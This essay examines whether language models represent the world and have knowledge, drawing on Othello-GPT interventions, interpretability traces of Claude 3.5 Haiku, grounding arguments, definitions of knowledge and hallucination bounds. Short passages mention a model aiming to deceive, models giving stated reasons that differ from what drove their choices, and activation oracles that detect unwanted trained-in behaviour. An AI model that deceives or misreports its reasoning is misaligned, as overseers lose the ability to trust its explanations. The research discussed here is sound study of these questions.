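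The fact-editing experiments call for caution because a strong enough change can override what the model ordinarily relies on. But those edits aimed directly at a chosen word, whereas in the Othello experiment the researchers specified only the state of a square. The rest of the network then produced the right set of moves for the changed board, even when that board could not occur in a legal game. This is good evidence that the model uses these activations as a record of the board. The record can also be wrong. After the intervention, it no longer matches the board that the moves produced, and the model's predictions contain the corresponding errors. Even better evidence could come from using probes to check whether errors in this record caused the model's own rare illegal moves.

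### One board or many local rules

A model can represent the board without having a compact grasp of the game. Nanda and colleagues found signs that Othello-GPT uses more than one method. If it always worked out the board and then the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet interventions on the board representation still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use the shortcut alongside that representation.

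According to Millière and Buckner, a 2024 analysis suggests that the model has a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually give the right result. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the same finding as thousands of separate rules that map board positions to moves. Also in 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested models on Othello, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that models that did well on existing tests could differ in how coherent their internal models were.

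These findings are consistent with Othello-GPT representing the board. A rule that leads from a board position to a move needs some record of the position, and the interventions changed that record. The findings do count against the idea that the model has discovered the few principles that a person would write down. A clerk who works out taxes from thousands of special cases still represents each client's income, though we might doubt that he understands the tax system.

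Whether Othello-GPT has a "world model" depends on how strictly the term is defined. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that recent research has converged on a modest definition, under which a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. This definition would be too weak if any activations counted as a representation. Activations that only recorded the list of moves would then qualify, because anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the board from that list. Millière and Buckner require that the internal structure preserve the relations in the domain and that the system's success depend on that structure. Othello-GPT appears to meet both requirements. Some cognitive scientists also require a world model to support planning, and there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves.

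*MetaOthello* also makes the test harder. Its training data come from several versions of the game, in which the same list of moves leads to different boards, so activations that depend only on the moves cannot match the right board in every version.

### The argument against the look-up table

Yetman uses Othello-GPT in a more general argument that representations drive some of what language models do. On the rival view, a language model is a huge look-up table that stores inputs with suitable outputs and retrieves those outputs, perhaps with some randomness. Yetman's argument has roughly four steps.

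1. A look-up table cannot deal with inputs unlike those it has stored. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give 13 × 12.
2. Language models sometimes deal with such inputs successfully.
3. So language models are not always working as look-up tables.
4. The only serious alternative is that they process representations, so at least sometimes they do.

Yetman defines a representation as a state that carries information about a feature in a form the system can exploit. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal part in producing that behaviour. Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't require that misrepresentation be possible. A driver who systematically misreads an accurate map will get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will arrive even if the map has every side street wrong, so accuracy doesn't determine success. Harding's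 criterion is still needed, though, because it requires only that a state could be wrong, and the map with the bad side streets is wrong whether or not anyone takes them.

For the second step, Yetman relies on two experiments. In one, Li and colleagues removed from Othello-GPT's training data every game that opened with C5, a quarter of the possible games. The retrained model still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on test games with all four openings. Yetman infers that it handled many board positions that weren't in its training data. Li and colleagues are more cautious, and point out that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the training games may have included some of the test positions. The result rules out a lookup table of complete move lists but not one of boards, although a model would have to work out the board from the moves before it could use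 one.

The other experiment, also by Patel and Pavlick, tested a GPT model on colours. The prompt gave 60 examples of colour codes with their names, such as [255, 165, 0] for orange, all from one part of the spectrum. The model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. The model scored 36% when the researchers rotated all the codes, which made almost every pairing new but kept the relations between colours the same. It scored 13% when they shuffled the pairings randomly. Memorized pairs of codes and names can't easily explain the score on rotated codes, though 36% is modest.

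The weakest premise is that representation is the only serious alternative to a look-up table. Yetman considers another possible alternative, a table that retrieves approximate matches. Such a table could translate English words into French by comparing pairs of letters. If it has no entry for "kitty", the table returns *chaton*, the French for "kitten", because both words contain "ki", "it" and "tt". Yetman replies that this table is not an alternative to representation, because it compares the new word with stored representations of letter pairs.

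This reply makes the conclusion easier to reach but less interesting. "Mitten" shares four letter pairs with "kitten", one more than "kitty" does, so the same table would also translate it as *chaton*. The table therefore doesn't represent kittens, though it may represent spelling. Yetman deliberately leaves open what models represent, so the example doesn't refute the argument. But someone who calls language models glorified look-up tables could accept that they represent patterns in text.

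Yetman also gives a reason to doubt that success on new inputs requires representation. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home from work along a memorized route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, which she has never done from work. She may use a map, but she could also get there by trying every road, or by a habit of turning right that happens to work in her town. Behaviour alone therefore can't establish the fourth step. Yetman accepts this and relies on probes and interventions to complete the case. They complete it for Othello-GPT, but the colour experiment, which is the one that used an actual language model, had no intervention.

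### Evidence from models of natural language

The Othello-GPT result is limited because the model learned from a closed system with exact rules, and its training games contained no false statements. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. So the result isn't peculiar to one small network, but the limitation remains because these models also learned from lists of moves.

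For models trained on ordinary text, the earlier evidence came mostly from probes. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that linear probes on Llama 2 could recover the locations of cities and landmarks and the dates of events. This is a striking structural correspondence between the activations and the world, but it doesn't show that the model uses the encoded locations to answer questions about geography.

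Interventions on commercial models address this gap. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. As Yetman reports, when they fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its original activation, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and described itself as the bridge. Raising a feature for brain science changed the model's choice of the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience. These features affect the output, but such extreme settings push the model far outside its normal range, where it may use a feature differently than it ordinarily does.

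The strongest evidence from 2025 comes from tracing whole chains of activity inside a model. Goldstein and Levinstein summarize two studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, by Ameisen and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues, which mapped the intermediate steps between particular inputs and outputs. When the model wrote verse, features for a rhyming word became active before it wrote the line ending in that word. To answer some factual questions, such as naming the capital of the state that Dallas is in, it combined separately stored facts in sequence. The same core features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, while language-specific parts of the network handled the final wording.

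The result about languages bears on whether a state is about Berlin or only about the word "Berlin". A state that responds to the same concept in English, French and Chinese can't simply stand for one string of letters, but it could still stand for something that texts in all three languages have in common. The researchers traced particular examples in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so their findings don't show how often models work this way. That model is also several generations behind current ones.

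Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models, which they call activation oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the oracles could answer questions very different from those in their training, and could uncover unwanted behaviour that further training had introduced in the other model. Oracles are a promising tool for finding out what a model contains, but they provide weaker evidence of representation than a simple probe does, because an oracle is itself a language model and may do much of the interpreting.

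### Can states learned from text be about the world?

A model's activations could pass all of Harding's tests and still represent nothing beyond text. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the general difficulty in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language only goes from one unknown word to another. A model trained on text alone seems to be in the same position.

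In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a language model can't learn meaning from the form of text alone. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can imitate one of them, although it has never seen anything on the islands. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not reply sensibly in the other islander's place, because it has no way to connect the word "catapult" with the object.

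Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus represents, but they doubt that the example shows what it is meant to. The octopus has information about the catapult, since it can predict what the islanders will say about it. It may also be able to form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. A causal theory doesn't obviously exclude the octopus either. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes a model's activations, so a causal chain connects cats to those activations. The thing represented needn't even cause the state that represents it. A barometer represents a coming storm, but a fall in air pressure causes both the storm and the reading.

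The octopus example also combines two questions, whether the octopus can refer to the catapult and how much it knows about it. Saul Kripke argued that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about, because their use of a name goes back through other speakers to the thing itself. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) extend this to language models, whose words could refer in the same way if the models count as members of a linguistic community. This plausibly explains how a model's output gets its meaning. But a person can recite a French sentence without understanding it, and its words still refer to the same things. So explaining what a model's words refer to doesn't settle what its internal states are about.

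Mollo and Millière (2025) offer a teleosemantic answer, which Millière and Buckner summarize. A model's internal states are causally connected to the world through the people who wrote the training text, but they seem to lack the function of tracking it, because next-token prediction doesn't directly reward truth. Mollo and Millière argue that later training can supply this function. When people rate answers partly for factual accuracy, training preserves internal states that help produce accurate answers, so tracking the facts becomes part of those states' function. On this view, a model can represent the world without a camera or a body, and having them wouldn't be enough for it to do so.

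Raters can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If most of them think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney", and it becomes unclear whether the resulting state has the function of tracking Australia's capital or the raters' opinions. This problem is less serious when the reward depends on the facts themselves, for example when a program runs a model's code to check whether it works.

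Earlier training may also contribute more than this argument implies. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it developed a record of the board, presumably because the record helped it predict them. The analogy is imperfect, because the moves in Othello determine what is on the board, while texts about Berlin don't determine what is in Berlin. If every document in the training data named Munich as the capital of Germany, a model's states would follow the documents. But a person who had read only those documents would make the same mistake, and we would say that she had a false belief about Germany, not a true belief about the documents. So learning about the world through text doesn't by itself mean that a model's states represent text rather than the world.

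Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model's makers construct a class of appropriate linguistic productions, and that the model directly represents this class rather than the world. The claim is about what the model as a whole represents, in the way that a scientific model represents a planet or an economy, so it could be right even if some states inside the model represent cities. Representing a fact about Berlin may help a model produce an appropriate sentence, because people who ask about Germany want true answers.

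## Do language models meet the philosophical definitions of knowledge?

A model could represent both Berlin and Germany without knowing that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Philosophers generally agree that knowledge requires more than representation, but they disagree about what else it requires. *Defining Knowledge* collects five accounts of knowledge and restates each as a condition that researchers could test on a language model. This makes it a useful framework, although it misdescribes two of the philosophers it draws on.

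### Five definitions

| Philosopher named | A model knows that p if and only if |
|---|---|
| Crispin Sartwell | p is true, and the model believes p as part of a coherent set of beliefs |
| Robert Nozick | p is true, the model believes p, and someone can at least partly interpret how it arrived at p |
| Timothy Williamson | the model has p in its "knowledge bank" |
| Linda Zagzebski | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the belief |
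| J. L. Austin | the model probably has a true, coherent belief in p, and probably also in the relevant propositions that follow from p |

In the simplest sense used here, a model believes p if it gives p high confidence compared with its rivals. To believe that the capital of Germany is Berlin, it must give "Berlin" a higher probability than "Hamburg" or "Munich" in the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". A high probability for the sentence as a whole isn't enough, since most models give a fairly high probability to anything grammatical.

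Sartwell needs a stronger sense of belief because he drops justification altogether. He excludes lucky guesses by denying that a guess is a belief, on the grounds that a real belief belongs to a system of related beliefs. *Defining Knowledge* turns this into a formal condition. A model believes p coherently if and only if

1. it believes p,
2. it believes every proposition q that p implies, and
3. it believes no proposition q that implies that p is false.

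Believing everything that p implies is too strong a requirement. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" implies "Berlin is the capital of Germany or the moon is made of cheese", and the same works with any other alternative. Anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would also have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody has proved yet. No human does this, so a model that doesn't either lacks nothing that people have. As Sartwell words it, the requirement is much weaker. He gives the example that nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, without having any related beliefs. The ban on contradictory beliefs is more reasonable, because although people break it too, they normally give up one of the beliefs when they notice the conflict.

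The table credits Nozick with the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and *Defining Knowledge* describes Gettier's counterexamples as a challenge to him. In fact Nozick published his theory in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), eighteen years after Gettier's paper and partly in response to it. He replaced justification with two conditions about what would happen if things were different. A person S knows that p if p is true, S believes it, and

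- if p were false, S would not believe it, and
- if circumstances were slightly different but p were still true, S would still believe it.

Philosophers call this truth-tracking because the belief must follow the facts as a thermometer's reading follows the temperature. Nozick added that S must form the belief by the same method in each case.

Williamson's view also has little to do with a bank of stored items. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that knowing is a mental state in its own right, which cannot be analysed into belief plus further ingredients. The state is factive, meaning that a person can know only what is true. Remembering is also factive, so nobody can remember that Munich is the capital of Germany. A bank that holds whatever a model can output would contain plenty of falsehoods. *Defining Knowledge* itself advises against defining knowledge as such a bank because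 this makes knowledge indistinguishable from belief, which is a good reason to reject the knowledge bank but not Williamson's view.

### One fact, two answers

A footnote in *Defining Knowledge* points out that a model might complete "The capital of Germany is __" with "Berlin", but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with "Hamburg". If a model gave these two answers every time, with high confidence in both, would it know that Berlin is the capital of Germany?

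A model that names Berlin as Germany's capital when asked one way and Hamburg when asked another passes the gap-filling test for knowing that the capital is Berlin, because one successful wording is enough. It doesn't meet Sartwell's definition of knowledge, because Germany has only one capital, so the model's belief that it is Hamburg contradicts its belief that it is Berlin.

The restated justification test is more lenient. The model passes if, when asked to explain its first answer, it writes that the German parliament sits in Berlin, because it then has a true belief with a correct rationale. *Defining Knowledge* reports a small trial with a similar outcome. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. It therefore failed the coherence test for "Platypuses are mammals", but it passed the justification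 test by explaining step by step that platypuses have fur and produce milk. Unlike the failure in the Hamburg example, this one is debatable, because "Mammals do not lay eggs" may be a generalization that allows exceptions. A zoologist who knows all about the platypus might say the same, much as people say that birds fly.

The model's belief that Berlin is the capital meets one of Nozick's two conditions but fails the other. If the treaty that reunited Germany in 1990 had named Bonn as the capital, the training text would have said so, and the model would presumably have completed the first sentence with "Bonn". So its belief would have changed with the facts. But the belief doesn't persist under slightly different circumstances in which Berlin is still the capital, since a change of wording is enough to produce "Hamburg". One could still say the model knows the capital by treating each wording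 as a separate method, but a teacher wouldn't say that a pupil knew the capital if she could name it only when the question was worded as she had practised.

On Williamson's view, the model can't know that Hamburg is the capital of Germany, because that is false. The knowledge-bank version of his view has the absurd result that the model knows both that Hamburg is the capital and that Berlin is. Williamson offers no checklist for deciding whether the model knows that Berlin is the capital, but he holds that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. The model answers Hamburg when the question is reworded, so it probably doesn't know that Berlin is the capital.

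On Zagzebski's definition, whether the model knows the answer depends on how it produced it. The model has a better claim to knowledge if it retrieves a fact about Germany, and the clumsier sentence disrupts the retrieval, than if "Berlin" only tends to follow the words "capital of Germany is". The two outputs don't show which is happening, though interventions on the activations might. It is harder to say what it would mean for a model to be motivated by truthfulness. *Defining Knowledge* suggests testing whether a model's activations differ between reliable and unreliable training text. Such a difference is measurable, but it falls well short of a motive.

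Under Austin's definition, whether a model knows something can depend on which questions count as relevant, and the definition doesn't determine this. *Defining Knowledge* suggests, as an example, that the probability of the model believing a relevant consequence should exceed 0.95. If researchers ask 40 relevant questions and the model gets only the one about "the city which is the capital" wrong, it scores 97.5% and counts as knowing that Berlin is the capital. If they ask only ten and it misses the same one, it scores 90% and doesn't count as knowing this.

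The definitions differ mostly in how much the Hamburg answer counts. Under coherence and tracking, it means the earlier success no longer counts, while for Austin it is one mistake among many. It makes no difference to the justification test, which seems a defect of the test. If a person confidently gave both answers, we would doubt that she had any settled belief for a rationale to support.

### What researchers say

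*Defining Knowledge* also reports a survey of 105 people on whether language models have knowledge now and whether they could have it in theory. About half of the respondents identified as philosophers and just over a third as computer scientists.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| They know now | 11% | 34% |
| They do not know now | 54% | 31% |
| They could know in theory | 24% | 55% |
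| They could not know in theory | 33% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer. Only 7% of the computer scientists and 22% of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know things, though the question didn't specify whether these included animals.

The survey also asked people to rate statements that put the five definitions into everyday language, using a story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. Zagzebski's definition was the most popular among philosophers, with 62% agreeing, as did 57% of computer scientists. Justified true belief was accepted by 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. The groups differed more about Sartwell's definition, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected. *Defining Knowledge* suggests that such differences explain the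 disagreement about language models. That is plausible, but group percentages can't show whether the people who favoured a definition also judged language models in line with it.

We can't infer what the two professions think from these figures, because the researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists, research groups and their own contacts at other universities. With about 38 computer scientists, the difference between 34% and 31% is roughly one person. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 34% would be about 15 percentage points either way. The gap between philosophers and computer scientists is too wide for chance alone to explain, but it could still reflect who chose to reply.

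### Whether models have beliefs

So far "belief" has meant little more than high confidence in a sentence. One can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows thinks that rain is more likely. A language model can't receive money, and it is unclear whether money would matter to it if it could. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore proposes looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to determine its output. The paper sets four conditions, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

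**Accuracy.** The marks should mostly be right on questions that the model's training has equipped it to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein draw on Donald Davidson, who argued that we can't make sense of someone's beliefs unless we assume that most of them are true. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that the marks track truth, because in any usable set of test sentences, truth is correlated with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. For example, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for truth in 2023, but the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

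**Coherence** requires a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true to mark its negation as false, and to keep the same mark when a sentence is reworded. Researchers can check this even when nobody knows the answer. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model shouldn't mark both as false. The model that answered "Hamburg" may still be coherent. Its internal state could mark Berlin as the capital under both wordings while something later in the network produces "Hamburg", in which case the model would believe the right answer despite giving the wrong one.

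**Uniformity** requires a model to encode truth in the same way across subjects, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against this. In work by Marks and Tegmark, the direction in activation space that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative phrasings. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is partly for researchers' benefit, since it lets them read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers. It is the least convincing of the conditions for having beliefs, because nobody requires a human brain to encode beliefs about geography and arithmetic in the same way.

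The model has to use the state to guide what it does. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy walk. If researchers shift its state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. Tests of this kind are harder than the ones on Othello-GPT because a belief can affect output in many ways. For example, a model that aimed to deceive would also need true beliefs, but it would use them to say different things.

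Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets these conditions. If none does, they think describing models as having beliefs would not be very useful.

Other philosophers would skip the search for an internal state. Eric Schwitzgebel defends "superficialism", on which having a belief is a matter of stable patterns in behaviour, whatever the system is made of. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested a modest version of this idea on models from four families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B. The models had to choose between two options, such as two drugs that each had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They also had to name the attribute that mattered most to the choice. From the choices on 400 problems, the researchers estimated a weight β for each attribute f, using the formula

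log(P(A) / P(B)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each option, β₀ is any general leaning towards A, and d_f is the number of levels by which A is better than B on attribute f.

Suppose a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.3 for adherence, with no general leaning. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and adherence, one level worse on safety, and equal on durability. The sum is 1.5 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% chance of choosing A. Efficacy contributes most to this sum. If the model chose A and gave adherence as its main reason, that reason would differ from the one inferred from its behaviour.

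On 100 new problems for each type of decision, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute that the model named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. The two differed in 42% of cases where the two leading attributes contributed almost equally, compared with 11% where one clearly dominated. To test which attribute had more influence on the choice, Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and deleted one attribute at a time from the descriptions. Deleting the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named one.

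So the choices follow a pattern that the models can only partly report. Freedman and Toni describe this as a weak form of superficial belief that falls short of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, and they note that the decisions were artificial. "Belief" is also a slightly odd word here, because putting efficacy before safety is a priority, not an opinion that could be true or false. The finding is more relevant to justification. If a model's stated reason often differs from what drove its choice, its explanation of why Berlin is the capital is weak evidence about why it answered "Berlin".

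### Reliability and false answers

The reliability view of justification requires only that a belief come from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. On this view, a track record might justify an answer better than an explanation does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that has only learned to predict text will be unreliable about certain facts, even if every sentence in its training text is true.

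"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, in the sense that nobody can work it out from other facts about the person, so a model that hasn't come across the date can only guess.

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many such dates a model is missing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, 20 of them of species she has seen only once. The chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Many one-off sightings suggest that there are many species she hasn't seen yet.

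Suppose that a training text contains many statements of birthdays, and that 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. By the same reasoning, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthday the text never gave. A base model, which is trained only to predict the next token, imitates its training text, so it will give dates for such people about as often as the text would. Nearly all of these dates will be wrong, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the model to answer at least about 20% of birthday questions falsely. Counting the facts that appear once gives an estimate of how much is missing, but the model does not necessarily get those particular facts wrong.

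The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 0.2, E = 364 and 100 million examples, this comes to

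0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand the formula gives no minimum. The rule that 20% seen once means 20% false answers is therefore an approximation for large amounts of text. It is a good approximation there because Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about s.

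When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The δ in the formula measures a weaker kind of calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the answers it rates above a certain threshold and the total probability of those same answers in the training text. Training on next-token prediction pushes δ towards zero because, if the totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those answers up or down would lower the prediction error.

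A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would give no false answers, but it would imitate its training text badly and δ would be large. The bound therefore doesn't make false answers inevitable for chat assistants, which receive further training. Kalai and colleagues attribute the false answers that persist after this training to how developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so it scored no better than a wrong answer. A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should abstain.

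This argument concerns facts that are both arbitrary and rare, and the capital of Germany isn't rare. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the bound and found no statistical reason for this kind of training to cause false answers about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. Models can still get such facts wrong for other reasons. They have notoriously invented references to publications, even though publications tend to appear in the training text more than once.

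Reliability also depends on how one describes the process, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose that a model correctly gives the birthday of an obscure chemist, which appeared once in its training data. "Answering questions about geography and history" may be a reliable process, "giving the birthdays of obscure people" is not, and "giving dates to which the model assigns a probability above 0.9" may be reliable again. The same problem arises for people, but with a model researchers can read off the probabilities, although someone reading the chat can't. If the model is calibrated at every level of probability, answers that it rates above 0.9 will be right more than 90% of the time. According to results that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

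### The argument that models meet none of the conditions

*The Epistemological AI Turn* (Krzanowski and Lipińska, 2026) takes justified true belief as the standard for knowledge and argues that language models meet none of its conditions.

- They do not believe anything, because to believe a proposition is to assent to it, and machines have no mental states with which to assent.
- They have no justification, because justification consists of reasons. A chain of reasoning printed by a model outlines how it formed an answer, not why the answer is correct.
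- They lack truth, because truth is correspondence with the facts, and models have no contact with the facts and aim only at accurate prediction.

Krzanowski and Lipińska conclude that attributing human-like knowledge to language models is a category mistake. They suggest calling what the models have "knowledgeS", where the S stands for "simulated".

The point about truth is the weakest. On the correspondence theory, a proposition is true if it corresponds with the facts, so "Berlin is the capital of Germany" is true no matter who or what says it. A model's lack of concern for the truth doesn't make its correct answers untrue, though it may well be a reason to deny that the model has beliefs or justification.

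Training a model to predict text settles little about whether it has beliefs, since tracking the truth may help it to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to natural selection, which favours reproduction rather than truth but still produced humans who track the truth about some things. A woman who is asleep still believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany without assenting to anything, which counts against the claim that belief requires a mental act of assent. We hold most of our beliefs this way most of the time. Krzanowski and Lipińska could answer that she would consciously assent if someone woke her and asked. The dispute would then be about whether knowledge requires consciousness, which is not a stated condition in the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

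Krzanowski and Lipińska grant that reliability theories of justification allow for knowledge in animals and machines, but their paper does not cover these theories. Their argument therefore works only if justification consists of reasons in the believer's own mind. Someone who accepts a reliability theory can say that a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, provided that the model has a state that works as a belief and gives the same answer when the question is reworded. They should deny that a model knows an obscure birthday if it got the date right but invents dates for other people with equal confidence.

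## Is there a more modest kind of knowledge that language models have?

Philosophers wrote the usual definitions of knowledge with people in mind. Language models might have a more modest kind of knowledge, and there are two proposals for what this could be. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, credit models with "instrumental knowledge", based on their ability to perform tasks. Budding credits some models with "tacit knowledge", based on how the network is organized internally.

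### Instrumental knowledge

Text from the internet is full of tasks that people have set and completed. "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", usually comes before a summary, and an English sentence followed by a French one may be a translation. A model that works out which task is under way can predict the next word better, because "TL;DR" makes a short restatement likely and a new topic unlikely. Yildirim and Paul call this inferring the task structure. In effect, the model computes something like

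P(next word | input, patterns of the language, task)

where nobody has labelled the task, so the model has to infer it from the input.

They define instrumental knowledge as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. A language model's abilities include inferring the task across a wide range of subjects and giving answers that are mostly true and relevant. They contrast instrumental knowledge with worldly knowledge, the kind people ordinarily have. Someone with worldly knowledge that p uses a world model to grasp what p is about. That model has to capture what causes what, as a mental simulation of how objects roll and fall does.

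A system could have plenty of instrumental knowledge and almost no worldly knowledge. Machine translation improved mainly through better statistics, not through programs that analyse meaning. A model might therefore translate "The glass fell off the table" perfectly using regularities within and between the two languages, without anything in it that corresponds to glass or gravity.

Yildirim and Paul illustrate the difference with two questions that they asked GPT-4 ten times each in 2023. They first asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and the model chose the ball on the box every time. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it answered eight times out of ten that the cube on the sphere is easier. Someone who pictured the objects would have no reason to change the answer. They suggest that the model may compare how plausible the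 phrases are, given which words tend to occur together, which works for common phrases but is less accurate for rarer ones.

They judged the answers by their own intuitions, and the right answer depends on details, since a small cube can rest stably on a large sphere that is fixed in place. But GPT-4's two usual answers conflict, whichever is right. The order of the options doesn't explain the change, because both questions put the round object on top in the first option. Still, two questions to one old model are more an illustration than a test. GPT-4 might even have had a world model of balancing that the word "ball" activated and "sphere" did not.

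Yildirim and Paul allow that language models may have some worldly knowledge. A compact model of how things roll and fall would help a language model compress, and so predict, many sentences. But there are other ways to compress text, and results like those on Othello-GPT come from small domains with very dense training data. Colour is also a simple domain, and people write about it a lot, yet in a study they cite of ordinary language models, similarities between the models' representations of colour words correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with similarities in how people see the colours.

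They therefore expect models to acquire about as much worldly knowledge as the common tasks in training require. A coarse simulation is enough to predict whether a spilled liquid will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a much finer one. Models should do worse at predicting the path, even if they predict the direction well.

### Three conditions for instrumental knowledge

In 2026 Paul gave a more exact account. A language model has instrumental knowledge that p if

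1. p is true,
2. the model has an "instrumental belief" that p, and
3. its generation of next words is reliable in that context.

This follows the traditional analysis of knowledge but replaces belief with instrumental belief and justification with reliability. Instrumental belief, like instrumental knowledge, is presumably an ability, so a model has an instrumental belief that p if it tends to produce p when a prompt calls for it.

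Paul's example is Koraku-en, a Japanese garden. Suppose someone asks a model which city the garden is in, and it correctly answers "Okayama". If the model tends to give this answer and not a rival one, it has the instrumental belief. If it also mostly gets the locations of well-known gardens right, its next-word generation is reliable in that context. It then has instrumental knowledge that Koraku-en is in Okayama, even if it has no inner map on which to place the garden. A model that confuses this garden with the Koraku-en in Tokyo, and names each city about half the time, lacks this knowledge because it is right only by luck when it answers "Okayama".

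The third condition depends on how widely we draw the context. Judged by Yildirim and Paul's intuitions, GPT-4 was right ten times out of ten about the ball and the box, but at most twice out of ten about the sphere and the cube. If each wording is a separate context, GPT-4 knew that a ball on a box is easier to balance but didn't know the same thing about a sphere on a cube. If the context is questions about balancing, it was right at most 12 times out of 20, which is hardly reliable, so it knew neither. This is the generality problem again. Narrow contexts fit a model's uneven performance well, but the narrower we make them, the less saying "it knows" helps us predict its next answer.

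Paul also assumes that current models lack world models. This is disputed because of the interventions on Othello-GPT and the tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku, although neither revealed anything like a simulation of falling objects. If Paul is wrong, her three conditions can still hold, and the model may have some worldly knowledge as well.

### Thermostats and search engines

A thermostat could have a screen that displays "The room is cold" whenever its metal strip bends far enough. In a cold room, the sentence is true, the strip puts the device into a state that makes it produce the sentence, and the process is reliable. If the words appear one after another, the device also generates next words. So it seems to meet Paul's conditions, at least if an instrumental belief is only a tendency to produce a sentence. An ordinary thermostat fails them because it has no words, which has little to do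 with how well it tracks the temperature.

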